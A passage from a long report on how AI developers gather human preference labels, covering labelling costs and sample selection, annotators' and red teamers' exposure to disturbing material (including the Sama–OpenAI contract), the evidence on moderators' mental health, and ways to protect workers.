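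The main experiments count examples rather than dollars, although demonstrations usually cost more than comparisons. If writing a demonstration takes half an hour at $20 an hour, it costs $15 with the usual overhead factor of 1.5. At $5 per comparison, a $50,000 budget then buys 2,500 of each, but demonstrations take 75% of the money. When Wang and colleagues allowed for different prices, the range of acceptable splits widened as demonstrations became relatively more expensive.

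*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar choice, between paying people to supply the correct label and paying them to compare two labels from an AI. Its method learns how to divide the budget between the two so that a statistical estimate is as precise as possible. The method could help a developer measure something in a large collection of text, though it wasn't designed for training chatbots.

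### Where the savings shrink

In an unfamiliar field, both the AI's labels and the reward model's confidence may be unreliable. RLTHF depends on the AI understanding the task at least roughly. To check that it did, the researchers had people review fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, taken from those most likely to be labelled correctly. If people often disagree with those labels, the developer has to rewrite the instructions or return to human labelling. But people aren't always more reliable in an unfamiliar field. The Skywork team found that language models with tools were more reliable than its own annotators on mathematics and programming, because few of the annotators could be experts in everything.

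Selection can also miss rare harms. If one answer in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, a random sample of 20,000 has about two examples. A selection method could search a million answers and send all of the roughly 100 dangerous ones to people, but only if the reward model's scores for them are uncertain. If the model gives them high scores with low uncertainty, people may never see any. Better selection doesn't replace red teaming, which can find these failures because people deliberately look for them.

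Minority views can disappear in the same way. If 90% of annotators prefer one answer, a reward model that predicts 90% looks confident, so a routing system will leave similar pairs to the AI. The AI then gives the majority's answer, and the new labels leave out the preference of the other 10%. The Skywork team prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and acknowledges that its strict guidelines may miss minority preferences. *Who Should We Listen to More?* tries to avoid the problem by judging each choice of human labels on how well the result represents several personas, not on average accuracy alone.

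### Why test sets need ordinary pairs

The best pairs for training are a poor test of a model's overall performance. Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs, of which 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are hard. It gets 5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong, so its overall error rate is 8.5%. A developer will measure an error rate of 40% if people check only the hard pairs, and 5% if they check only the pairs that the judge is sure about.

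A random sample avoids this. The developer can also check a larger share of the hard pairs, as long as every pair has a known chance of selection. If people check half of the hard pairs and one in fifteen of the easy ones, they will find about 200 mistakes among 500 hard pairs and 30 among 600 easy ones. Dividing 230 mistakes by 1,100 checks gives a misleading 21%. Counting each hard mistake twice and each easy one fifteen times gives the correct rate of 8.5%, or 850 mistakes in 10,000 pairs.

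In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) used the same kind of correction to combine AI labels with a few hundred human ones, for example to measure how the amount of hate speech differs between websites. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, they got more accurate results by keeping the AI's probabilities, such as 70% hateful and 30% not, than by keeping only its final choice.

With Claude Sonnet 5, the version of the correction that also learned from the human labels had a typical error 11–21% lower than using human labels alone. If error falls with the square root of the number of labels, as it usually does in surveys, matching that improvement with human labels alone would take about 25–60% more of them. This saving is much smaller than the tenfold savings researchers report for training.

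## Which annotators see disturbing material, and why?

Better selection of the answers to label reduces the number of labels needed, but it can make the labeling more unpleasant. If a method searches a large pool for rare violent answers, its annotators read far more violence than they would in a random sample.

People have to read such answers because a model can't learn what to avoid from harmless examples alone. A filter that blocks threats learns from texts labeled as threatening. To teach a chatbot to refuse a question about poisoning someone, developers can train it on the question, an answer that complies, and a label showing that a refusal was better. Someone may have to write the question, provoke the bad answer, read it or rank it. An AI judge can do the ranking, as in *Constitutional AI*, but people still have to read harmful answers to check its judgments of harmfulness.

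### Comparing answers to harmful prompts

At three minutes per judgement and 30 hours a week, an annotator compares 600 pairs of answers a week. If 1% of the prompts ask for something violent or abusive, the annotator sees six such prompts a week. On a project that trains a model to be harmless, nearly all 600 could be like this. Even when one answer is a polite refusal, the annotator has to read the other to compare them.

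The crowdworkers in Anthropic's early red-teaming project did several of these jobs at once. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that the workers were untrained and both provoked the model and assessed its replies. When they chose between two answers, they were producing preference labels, even though Anthropic called the project red teaming.

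News reports rarely describe this kind of exposure clearly. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* describes annotators who mark content as "helpful" or "offensive" to improve AI models, and reports that much of what the women see is violent or abusive. This work is close to preference labelling, but the article combines several news reports, so the violent material may have come from other jobs, such as content moderation.

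### Labelling toxic text for OpenAI

The best-known case, reported for Time magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), involved workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text passages, some describing child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in graphic detail. About three dozen workers labelled the passages in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that it later built into ChatGPT to catch toxic output.

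Sama's workers did toxicity labelling, not preference labelling. The InstructGPT annotators were a separate group, but the two are easy to confuse because they were about the same size and worked for the same client.

Perrigo reviewed payslips and internal documents and interviewed four of the Sama workers. The companies disputed some of the findings:

| | Workers and documents | Companies |
|---|---|---|
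| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | 70, according to Sama |
| Hourly pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74, according to Sama |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, according to all four workers | Individual and group sessions available at any time, according to Sama |
| Value of the contracts | About $200,000 when signed | About $150,000 after early cancellation, according to OpenAI |

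OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. It also said it had understood that workers could opt out of any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally.

The disagreement over volume greatly affects the picture of what the work was like. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 70 passages a shift, a worker has nearly eight minutes for each one. At 250, the average is two minutes and ten seconds, while a 1,000-word passage takes about four minutes just to read. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which comes to $1.61 per passage at the slower pace and 45 cents at the faster one. The faster pace also means that workers read more descriptions of abuse in a day.

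The $12.50 rate was six to nine times the workers' take-home pay. That is far above the overhead factor of 1.5 in the $5 example, although the figures aren't directly comparable because take-home pay excludes tax. Sama said the rate also covered benefits, infrastructure, quality analysts and team leaders.

The most junior workers earned a basic salary of $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. When Sama ended the project, the workers were protected from the material, but most moved to other jobs without the bonus and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families".

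### Labelling images and video

Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI in February 2022, in a pilot project that appeared to be unrelated to ChatGPT. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said that the original agreement didn't mention illegal content and that OpenAI's later instructions did. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said that it had never intended to collect such material and had not opened those images.

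Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. According to Perrigo, its managers gave workers another reason for the cancellation: Time had just published an investigation into Sama's content moderation for Facebook.

Some annotators see disturbing images for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an article by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, describes workers who sort and annotate thousands of crime-scene photographs to train an AI system to write autopsy reports. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi labour group with about 800 members, said that labellers have to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them. This work is not preference labelling. The disturbing material is hard to avoid because a system that writes autopsy reports has to recognise injuries.

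In the same article, AFP interviews Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, Colombia, who works for five labelling platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. She complains that nobody knows workers like her exist. AFP doesn't report that she sees disturbing material, so her case is evidence only about pay and working conditions.

Reports from India mostly concern moderation. *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate* on the news site Siasat retells a Guardian report about Monsumi Murmu, a 26-year-old in a village in Jharkhand. She earns roughly 20,000 rupees a month and watches at least 800 videos and images a day, many of them showing violence or sexual abuse. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that would leave at most 36 seconds for each. She classifies possible violations that software has flagged, which is platform moderation, although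 her decisions also help train the software. Someone comparing chatbot answers at three minutes per pair would compare 160 pairs in the same time, usually without pictures or sound.

### What is different about red teaming

Unlike moderators, who review what strangers have posted, red teamers help create the harmful content. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this puts a particular strain on red teamers. A red teamer repeatedly imagines what a malicious user might want, plays that person in a conversation with the model, and documents any harmful answer and how harmful it could be. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, for example, a red teamer may have to learn how racists write.

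Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems in the summer of 2023, and interviewed 22. One participant had read white supremacist blogs to absorb their language, then taken it back to the team to discuss. They found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another red teamer found it reassuring to work from a prepared list of prompts that someone else had come up with. This supports the argument that writing the prompt can be distressing, apart from reading the answer.

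Pendse and colleagues support their argument with research on other activities. Several studies of American veterans found more symptoms of post-traumatic stress among those who had killed someone, even after accounting for how much violence they had seen. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman, although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. Some actors who played seriously ill patients for medical trainees began to experience similar symptoms in daily life.

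These comparisons make the argument plausible but can't show how often red teaming harms people. Killing someone in a war is very different from typing a hostile prompt, and a chatbot that produces a racist joke doesn't imitate someone in pain. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data from red teamers, and they acknowledge that the red teamers in Anthropic's project felt positive about the task. That finding may be too favourable, because people who disliked the work could stop, and a small minority of workers produced most of the conversations.

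Red teamers may also spend less time with the material. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, they spent a median of 15 hours a week on it and an hour and a half at a stretch. Among all respondents, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week, and the median stretch was three and a half hours. But only nine respondents were red teamers, and most of the sample were full-time employees, whose hours may differ from freelancers'.

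The people best at finding a particular kind of harmful content may also be the ones it hurts most. Someone who has often heard slurs against their own religion may know coded insults that other testers would miss. One red teamer in the *AURA* interviews wanted a varied team for this reason, but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive claims about yourself can have a lasting effect. Pendse and colleagues predict that automating routine attacks may concentrate the strain further by leaving people with the strangest and most disturbing ones, but nobody has tested this.

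Annotators may do similar work under another job title. According to Dawn, workers who have sued Scale AI in the United States said they had to talk with a chatbot about topics such as suicide, poisoning and murder. This resembles red teaming, but it could also have been part of a preference-labelling task, since the article doesn't say what they did with the answers. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases. It acknowledged that some of its work involves sensitive content, but said it always warns workers in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline.

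### How working conditions shape exposure

People can't avoid disturbing material if they don't know a job involves it. Priyam Vadaliya, a researcher at the Aapti Institute in India, told the Indian news site BehanBox that online advertisements for easy part-time work often leave out the nature of the job, the hours and the final customer. One worker interviewed by Zhang and colleagues had expected the job to be "really easy", and several wanted clearer warnings about the tasks and content. Another suggested asking recruits what they were comfortable with and offering them alternative assignments.

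An accurate job description at hiring is little help if the work later changes. Raina Singh, whom The Guardian also interviewed, took a data-annotation job in Uttar Pradesh that paid around 35,000 rupees a month. She began by checking short text messages for scams. After six months, her employer moved her without notice from annotation to moderation, on a project linked to an adult entertainment site, where she had to flag and remove child sexual abuse material. Her complaints changed nothing, and a manager told her it was "God's work". The employer later moved her to sorting pornography.

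Moves like this may be common, because many people do more than one of these jobs. Of the 51 moderators in the *AURA* survey, 24 also labelled data, and four of the nine red teamers did both moderation and data labelling. A preference annotator could therefore spend one week comparing recipes and the next labelling hate speech, without changing employer.

Confidentiality agreements make it harder for annotators to warn others about distressing projects. Members of the Data Labelers Association want an end to agreements that 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* calls "draconian". A contractor who describes a distressing project in public may lose the next one. Pendse and colleagues suggest that agreements covering a model's weaknesses may still allow testers to talk about their feelings, but a worker without a lawyer may be reluctant to rely on that. Red teamers on a company's own staff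 usually have more secure jobs, but Gillespie and colleagues note that they may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request.

Workers on piece rates can lose money when they use their right to stop. If a task pays 25 cents on completion and a worker abandons it halfway through because of a violent image, they may earn nothing for that time. They also lose income if they take a walk to recover. Hourly pay doesn't remove the pressure to continue when employers set targets. Sama paid commission for accuracy and speed. Many of the workers Zhang and colleagues interviewed felt pushed to work long hours because employers measured their output by time or by how much they reviewed.

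Annotators who work from home also lack the company of colleagues who have seen the same material, which an office provides even when it is a bad place to do this work. Murmu works on her family's veranda, one of the few places with a mobile signal. After difficult days, her mother sits with her at night.

Responsibility is hard to trace when there are several companies between the worker and the client. BehanBox describes a person in the Indian city of Chittoor who works at an outsourcing centre, is employed by a start-up in Hyderabad and labels data for a company in London. Vendors compete on labour costs, so a vendor that pays for longer breaks or counselling may lose the contract to a cheaper one. A client could prevent this by paying for these protections separately.

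Two projects that present workers' own accounts describe similar problems in other countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers data workers in the United States and lists problems including time pressure, inadequate training and a lack of mental-health protections. In Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany chose their own questions, studied their workplaces with colleagues, and presented the results as essays, films or comics. This approach can uncover practices that an outside researcher wouldn't know to ask about, but 19 self-directed inquiries can't show how common those practices are.

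### How many preference annotators are exposed?

No AI developer or vendor appears to have published a count of how many preference annotators see disturbing material, or how often. The available totals cover much broader groups. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million data workers worldwide, which doesn't separate people who compare chatbot answers from those who label street signs. Anthropic's figure of roughly 50,000 people with access to its feedback platforms covers a more relevant group, but doesn't show how many of them worked on harmful prompts.

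The *AURA* survey comes closest to measuring exposure across different jobs. At least half of its respondents had seen nearly every category of harmful content it asked about. But it recruited respondents through contacts, referrals and companies that did this kind of work, so people with heavy exposure were probably more likely to take part. It also grouped preference labelling with every other kind of data labelling.

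Vendors could produce a better estimate from their payment records. They would need to mark which projects contain violent, sexual or hateful material, then count the annotators on each and the hours they worked. A count of projects alone would be misleading, because one annotator might see a single violent answer in a month while another reads them all day.

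## How strong is the evidence that this work damages mental health?

Content moderators report much more distress than the general population, and psychiatrists have diagnosed some of them with serious illnesses. It is less clear how many of them became ill because of the work. Almost nobody has measured the mental health of people who compare chatbot answers. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) notes that there are only a few recent scientific studies of moderators' wellbeing and little agreement on what to measure. Ryan (2026) writes in *Trauma behind the algorithm*, a philosophical analysis of work with violent material, that there is even less research on annotators.

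Some findings about moderators probably apply to annotators. People in both jobs may read about violence, work to quotas, and sign agreements that stop them from talking about the work. But moderators mostly review pictures and video, while people who compare model answers mostly read text, and their exposure varies far more. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators who spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material. An annotator who gets six violent prompts among 600 a week, as in the earlier example, spends about 18 minutes a week on them. If all 600 prompts were harmful, it would be 30 hours.

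### When work counts as trauma

Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) include intrusive memories, flashbacks, constant alertness and avoidance of reminders. Doctors diagnose it only in someone who has experienced a qualifying trauma. Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, has listed repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events as a qualifying trauma. Exposure through pictures and film counts only if it is part of the person's work, so a moderator who reviews videos of beheadings can meet the trauma requirement.

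It isn't obvious how this rule applies to preference annotators. If a chatbot invents a murder, the details may not count, because no traumatic event took place. The annotator may still find the text upsetting, and people can become depressed without any qualifying trauma. Ryan argues that moderators suffer partly because they can't tell whether what they are watching is real. Annotators who know that a model wrote the text may avoid that strain, but some also label text written by people.

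### What questionnaires and interviews found

Gauthier and colleagues recruited the 166 moderators by emailing contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On questionnaires, 43 moderators (25.9%) scored above the cut-off for PTSD, and 48.5% scored above the one for depression. A score above the cut-off is called a probable diagnosis, which is weaker evidence than a diagnosis made in an interview. The paper also gives a PTSD figure of 47.8% and at one point applies it to the whole sample, but this figure is the same 43 people as a share of the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma.

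The researchers also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or worked in technology support and didn't expect to see distressing material. The two groups were similar in age, education and income. Everyone filled in questionnaires and spoke to a trained clinical interviewer:

| Measure | 19 moderators | 26 comparison workers |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 5 (26.3%) | 4 (15.4%) |
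| Current PTSD, interview | 1 (5.3%) | 0 |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 8 (42.1%) | 8 (30.8%) |
| Current mood disorder, interview | 3 (15.8%) | 0 |
| Major depression at some point in life, interview | 11 (57.9%) | 7 (26.9%) |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, questionnaire | 17 (89.5%) | 13 (50.0%) |
| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 2 (10.5%) | 10 (38.5%) |

The questionnaires identified many more cases than the interviewers did. Across both groups, 16 people scored above the cut-off for depression, but interviewers found a current mood disorder in only three. A questionnaire adds up how often someone has slept badly or felt hopeless in the past two weeks. An interviewer can also ask whether something else, such as a new baby, explains the poor sleep, and check whether the symptoms meet the diagnostic criteria.

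For PTSD, the questionnaire and the interviews also seem to have covered different traumas. On the questionnaire, about two-thirds of the comparison workers reported a qualifying trauma, which could have been a car crash or an assault. The interviewers recorded a qualifying trauma for only one of them, apparently because they asked about distressing material at work. The questionnaire results could therefore include symptoms unrelated to the workers' jobs.

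This also affects the most striking number in the study. Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe, with group averages 1.5 standard deviations apart (d = 1.50), which is normally a very large difference. But the moderators averaged only 5.6 points on a scale that goes up to 80, and the comparison workers averaged 0.04. The interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, so 25 of the 26 comparison workers apparently counted as zero, whatever other symptoms they had. When scores in one group barely vary, even a modest difference in points produces a large d.

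The paper reports that moderators were 8.22 times as likely as comparison workers to have a current mood disorder. This ratio is based on three cases among moderators and none among comparison workers, so calculating it required a statistical correction for the zero. If one comparison worker had had a mood disorder, the ratio would have been about 4. If chance alone determined which three of the 45 people had a mood disorder, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time. Three months later, the groups no longer differed in mood disorders.

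The difference in lifetime depression rests on more cases, 11 against 7, but it includes episodes from before people started the job. Moderation may have made some of them depressed, or people with a history of depression may have been more likely to become moderators. Gauthier and colleagues didn't assess participants before they started the job, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

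They also compare the questionnaire results with rates in the general population, where at most 10.4% of people have major depression in a given year. Among American moderators, 42.1% scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for depression, about four times that rate, but so did 30.8% of the comparison workers. Much of the gap with the general population must therefore come from the questionnaire itself or from something both groups had in common, such as the pandemic, which overlapped with part of the study. The questionnaires showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups in PTSD or depression.

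The interviews covered too few people to show that PTSD is rare among moderators. One case in 19 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from close to zero to about 26%. The interviews also did not include any of the 166 international moderators, whose rate of illness could be quite different because they were paid less. Most of them earned $30,000 a year or less, while more than half of the American moderators earned at least $90,000.

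### Does more exposure mean more harm?

Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, surveyed 167 moderators online. Of those who answered the questions about psychological distress, 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range. (Pendse and colleagues mistakenly give this figure as 93.1%, which is the share who scored above the healthy range.) Moderators who saw distressing material every day reported more distress and more secondary trauma (symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering) than those who saw it less than once a month.

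Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, found the same pattern among 160 moderators at an entertainment company. About 35% of those exposed daily had healthy or low distress scores, compared with about 66% of the rest.

They call this a dose–response effect, a term that suggests harm rises steadily with exposure, but in their data almost all of the difference is between people exposed daily and everyone else. People exposed daily scored 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than people exposed weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than people exposed less often. The two less exposed groups therefore differed by only about 0.2 points.

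Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that the hours a day spent on distressing material didn't predict the severity of PTSD or depression in either of their samples. They conclude that workplace conditions and how people respond to stress also influence the risk.

These results may not conflict, because the researchers measured exposure differently. Spence and colleagues asked how often moderators saw something distressing. That measure puts an annotator who reads one violent answer each working day in the same group as a moderator who watches hundreds of violent videos. Gauthier and colleagues counted hours, but nearly everyone in their samples had substantial exposure, typically about four hours a day or less. They suggest that employers' limits on exposure may have hidden an effect that would appear over a wider range of hours. Daily exposure may be worse than occasional exposure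 even if a third hour each day adds little to the first two.

The samples were also too small to rule out an important effect of longer hours. In the international sample, each extra hour a day was associated with 0.64 more points on the 80-point PTSD scale, but the margin of error ran from 0.64 fewer points to 1.91 more. Four extra hours a day could therefore mean anything from 2.6 fewer points to 7.6 more, so this result doesn't justify doubling moderators' hours.

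Gauthier and colleagues may also have accidentally hidden harm from long hours, because they put hours, the number of intrusive memories and the distress those memories caused into the same analysis. If longer hours cause more intrusive memories, and those memories cause PTSD, then comparing only people with equally distressing memories removes the route by which hours do harm, and longer hours look safe.

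Something similar may have happened in the 2024 survey. The link between exposure and distress was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. They conclude that a good working environment protects moderators. That may be true, but they acknowledge that difficulty in disengaging from the work could be a symptom of distress. If it is, accounting for it could hide the effect of exposure on distress.

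### Causes or symptoms?

The best predictors in Gauthier and colleagues' study were closely related to the illnesses they predicted. Distress from intrusive memories predicted more severe PTSD in the international sample, but intrusive memories are a symptom of PTSD. Negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser" were the strongest predictor of depression, but depression is likely to cause such thoughts. Avoidant coping, which includes denial and using alcohol to deal with stress, overlaps with the avoidance characteristic of PTSD.

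Negative thoughts and avoidant coping at the start of the study predicted more severe PTSD and depression three months later, but the analysis didn't adjust for how ill people already were. This makes it hard to separate causes from symptoms, even though the study followed people over time. Someone who was depressed in January would probably report negative thoughts in January and depression in April, even if the thoughts had no effect of their own.

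Worse workplace culture was associated with more severe depression in both samples, but not with more severe PTSD. Culture was measured with questions such as whether wellness was part of the company's culture and whether moderators had access to mental health resources. A bad workplace can make people depressed, but depressed people may also judge their workplace more harshly. None of the workplace measures predicted symptoms three months later, which weakens the case that culture was the cause. However, the follow-up was short and the American sample was small.

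### The diagnoses in Kenya

The Kenyan cases come from clinical examinations and seem far more severe. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with PTSD and other conditions. Lawyers filed his reports with Nairobi's employment and labour relations court on December 4, 2024, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* lists the conditions as severe PTSD, generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder.

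The moderators are suing Meta and Sama, the outsourcing company they had worked for, which also labelled toxic text for OpenAI. The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* reports that they described reviewing graphic material for eight hours in a row, and sometimes ten hours a day. That is two to three times the average daily exposure in Gauthier and colleagues' international sample. Many cried during the examinations. Kanyanya said in his affidavit that many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

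A senior psychiatrist's examination is better evidence about an individual than a questionnaire. But these cases can't show how common such illnesses are among moderators, because everyone Kanyanya examined seems to have been involved in the lawsuit. The Citizen reports 185 claimants, of whom he examined 140. If more than 140 received a diagnosis, nearly everyone he saw must have been ill.

People who have been harmed are more likely to join a lawsuit, so the rate of PTSD among claimants can overstate the rate among all workers. Suppose 1,000 people do a job and 200 of them develop PTSD. If 60% of those with PTSD join a lawsuit and only 5% of the rest do, the claimants include 120 people with PTSD and 40 without it. The rate among claimants would be 75%, although the rate among all 1,000 workers is 20%.

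The claimants are each seeking 50 million Kenyan shillings for mental distress. This could encourage some of them to exaggerate, though the press reports contain no evidence that anyone did. They also describe other hardships that could have made them ill. Some had moved to Kenya for the job and lived in dormitories with strangers. All of them say their dismissal was unlawful, and they allege forced labour. A medical report can establish that someone has PTSD or depression, but it is harder to determine how much the videos contributed.

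A single case can provide better evidence of the link when the symptoms match the material. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman who came to a psychiatric clinic in Barcelona with PTSD after moderating content for five years, including images of sexual assault and paedophilia. She had no earlier psychiatric record. She had daily panic attacks and intrusive images of what she had seen, and she avoided her son though she was intensely afraid for his safety. Therapy and the antidepressant sertraline helped only partly. Those particular fears would be hard to explain without the job, but the case doesn't show how many other moderators develop PTSD.

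### Who is missing from the studies

Distressed moderators may be more willing to answer a survey about distress, which would make the problem look more common than it is. The 2024 survey recruited people through social media and professional networks, so nobody knows how many saw it and ignored it. Spence and DeMarco had a much better sample, with replies from 160 of about 200 moderators at the company. They found moderate or severe distress in 24.4%, compared with 34.6% in the 2024 survey. The two groups also differed in age, sex and location, and those differences, rather than the recruitment method, may explain the gap.

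Even an 80% response rate leaves some uncertainty. The true figure for the company could be anywhere from 19.5%, if none of the roughly 40 people who didn't answer had moderate or severe distress, to 39.5%, if all of them did. Even 19.5% is higher than the 17.2% that an earlier study found among students, but only slightly.

Almost all of this research leaves out people who have quit, which probably makes the work look safer than it is. A survey of current moderators misses anyone who left because the job made them ill. This could explain why the 2024 survey found no link between distress and how long people had been moderators, although moderators may also get used to the material.

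A survey taken at one moment also can't show what people were like before they took the job. Poverty, migration or an earlier trauma may lead someone to accept unpleasant work and also raise their risk of depression. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months, much longer than Gauthier and colleagues did. But all the moderators it followed were using a psychological support programme, so it provides little evidence about moderators without one.

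Few of these studies have a comparison group, and a good one is hard to choose. Customer support is also stressful, so comparing moderators with customer support workers would make moderation look less harmful. In Spence and DeMarco's sample, 89 people had moved from customer support to moderation, and half of them said their wellbeing had improved. The company's wellbeing service for moderators may be part of the reason.

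Heavy exposure probably harms some moderators. The link with daily exposure appeared in two quite different samples, some patients' symptoms match what they saw at work, and other jobs that involve other people's trauma carry similar risks. The size of the harm is still very uncertain, and Gauthier and colleagues say that their research doesn't show that moderation causes mental health problems.

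### An experiment with red teamers

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 participants' distress before and after they spent 45 minutes trying to make models such as ChatGPT and Gemini produce insulting stereotypes about people like themselves. The participants were students or graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. One participant, for example, asked a model to play a man in his fifties with a new colleague from a regional university.

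Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100. It rose significantly, with an effect size of 1.08, meaning the average rise was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes. This effect size isn't comparable with the 1.50 in Gauthier and colleagues' study, which measured a difference between two groups. Participants also felt more negative emotions and became less confident that other people valued their group, but their own self-esteem didn't change significantly.

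The experiment shows that text alone can upset people quickly, at least when it insults them personally, but it doesn't show lasting harm. The researchers took the second measurement straight after the task and had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of the insults from that of a demanding task. People who found the task more frustrating also had a larger increase in negative emotions, and 14 of the 20 participants wanted more time. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support, but none reported lasting distress.

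Professional annotators might react more or less strongly than the participants did. They may do similar work for months, while the participants had one session, a meditation break and a conversation with the researchers afterwards. The researchers also excluded seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested that they were at risk. A vendor that doesn't screen its annotators would give the work to some people at similar risk. On the other hand, annotators who judge answers about strangers may find them less painful than insults about themselves.

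### What would settle the question

A convincing study would have to assess annotators before they see any harmful material. Researchers could recruit people who had already agreed to work on a harmful-content project, then randomly assign some to start immediately and others to do ordinary labelling for the first six months. Nobody would have to do work they hadn't accepted, and if the first group became more distressed than the second, earlier illness or poverty would be an unlikely explanation.

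Interviewers who didn't know which group a person was in would make the diagnoses. The vendor's records would show how many harmful answers each person had read and for how long, which is more reliable than asking them to remember. The study would need separate text and image groups to find out whether text is less harmful. Researchers would also have to keep contacting people who quit, and follow everyone for at least a year or two. The random comparison, however, would end when the second group started.

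Such a study would need far more than 45 people. If the work raised the rate of PTSD from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Gauthier and colleagues paid their American participants $200 for completing the questionnaires and interviews. At $200 per person per round, three rounds with 860 people would cost $516,000, about the same as the labelling contract Lambert described. Paying the interviewers would add a good deal more.

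## What protects annotators, and what does protection cost?

The surest way to protect annotators is to give them less harmful material to read. Other measures, from blurred images to counselling, are meant to limit the effect of the rest. Many of them are cheap, but there is little evidence that they work. Researchers have tested image filters in experiments and, without a control group, followed moderators through a support programme. No controlled trial seems to have tested any safeguard on people who compare chatbot answers.

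### Keeping harmful material away from people

Discarding duplicates costs almost nothing. If software recognises a passage that someone has already labelled, it can reuse the label, so nobody has to read the passage again.

Asking fewer people to judge each harmful pair also reduces exposure. Using one annotator per pair instead of three would cut the amount of violent text annotators read by two-thirds, but in the earlier calculation one annotator was right 75.5% of the time and a majority of three 85%. As a compromise, a vendor could ask for more judgements only when the first annotator is unsure.

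AI pre-labelling can remove much more. A model sorts the material, and people read only the passages it is unsure about. Suppose 10,000 passages include 1,000 harmful ones, and the model sorts them like this:

| The model's decision | Passages | Actually harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that the passage is harmless | 8,500 | 20 |
| Confident that the passage is harmful | 600 | 580 |
| Unsure | 900 | 400 |

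Annotators now read 400 harmful passages instead of 1,000. But 44% of what they read is harmful, compared with 10% before.

People also have to check the model's high-confidence decisions, since classifiers trained on AI labels can assign high confidence to wrong labels. A random check of 5% adds 455 passages, about 30 of them harmful. It would probably find only one of the 20 harmful passages the model missed. Finding half of those 20 would mean reading about 4,250 passages, which takes a lot of time but causes little distress, because nearly all are harmless.

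With the 5% check, people read 1,355 passages, of which about 430 are harmful. If five annotators share them equally, each reads 86 harmful passages instead of 200. But if the employer takes on more material so that each annotator still reads 2,000 passages, each reads about 630 harmful ones, three times as many as without pre-labelling. Pre-labelling therefore protects annotators only if the employer doesn't fill all the time saved with more of the same work.

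Pendse and colleagues predict that automated red teaming will leave people with worse material than average, because automated methods may miss material unlike their training data. It is unclear whether the same would happen in toxicity labelling. The passages left for people could instead be milder than average, since a graphic description of torture may be easier for a model to classify than an insulting joke.

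Content workers disagree about how much automation can do. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed welcomed it because it could reduce the amount of harmful material they see. Another asked what to do when a model gives different answers to the same question about whether a term is sexual. Many had little automated help in 2023, when 26 of the survey's 67 respondents had no tool for grouping similar items.

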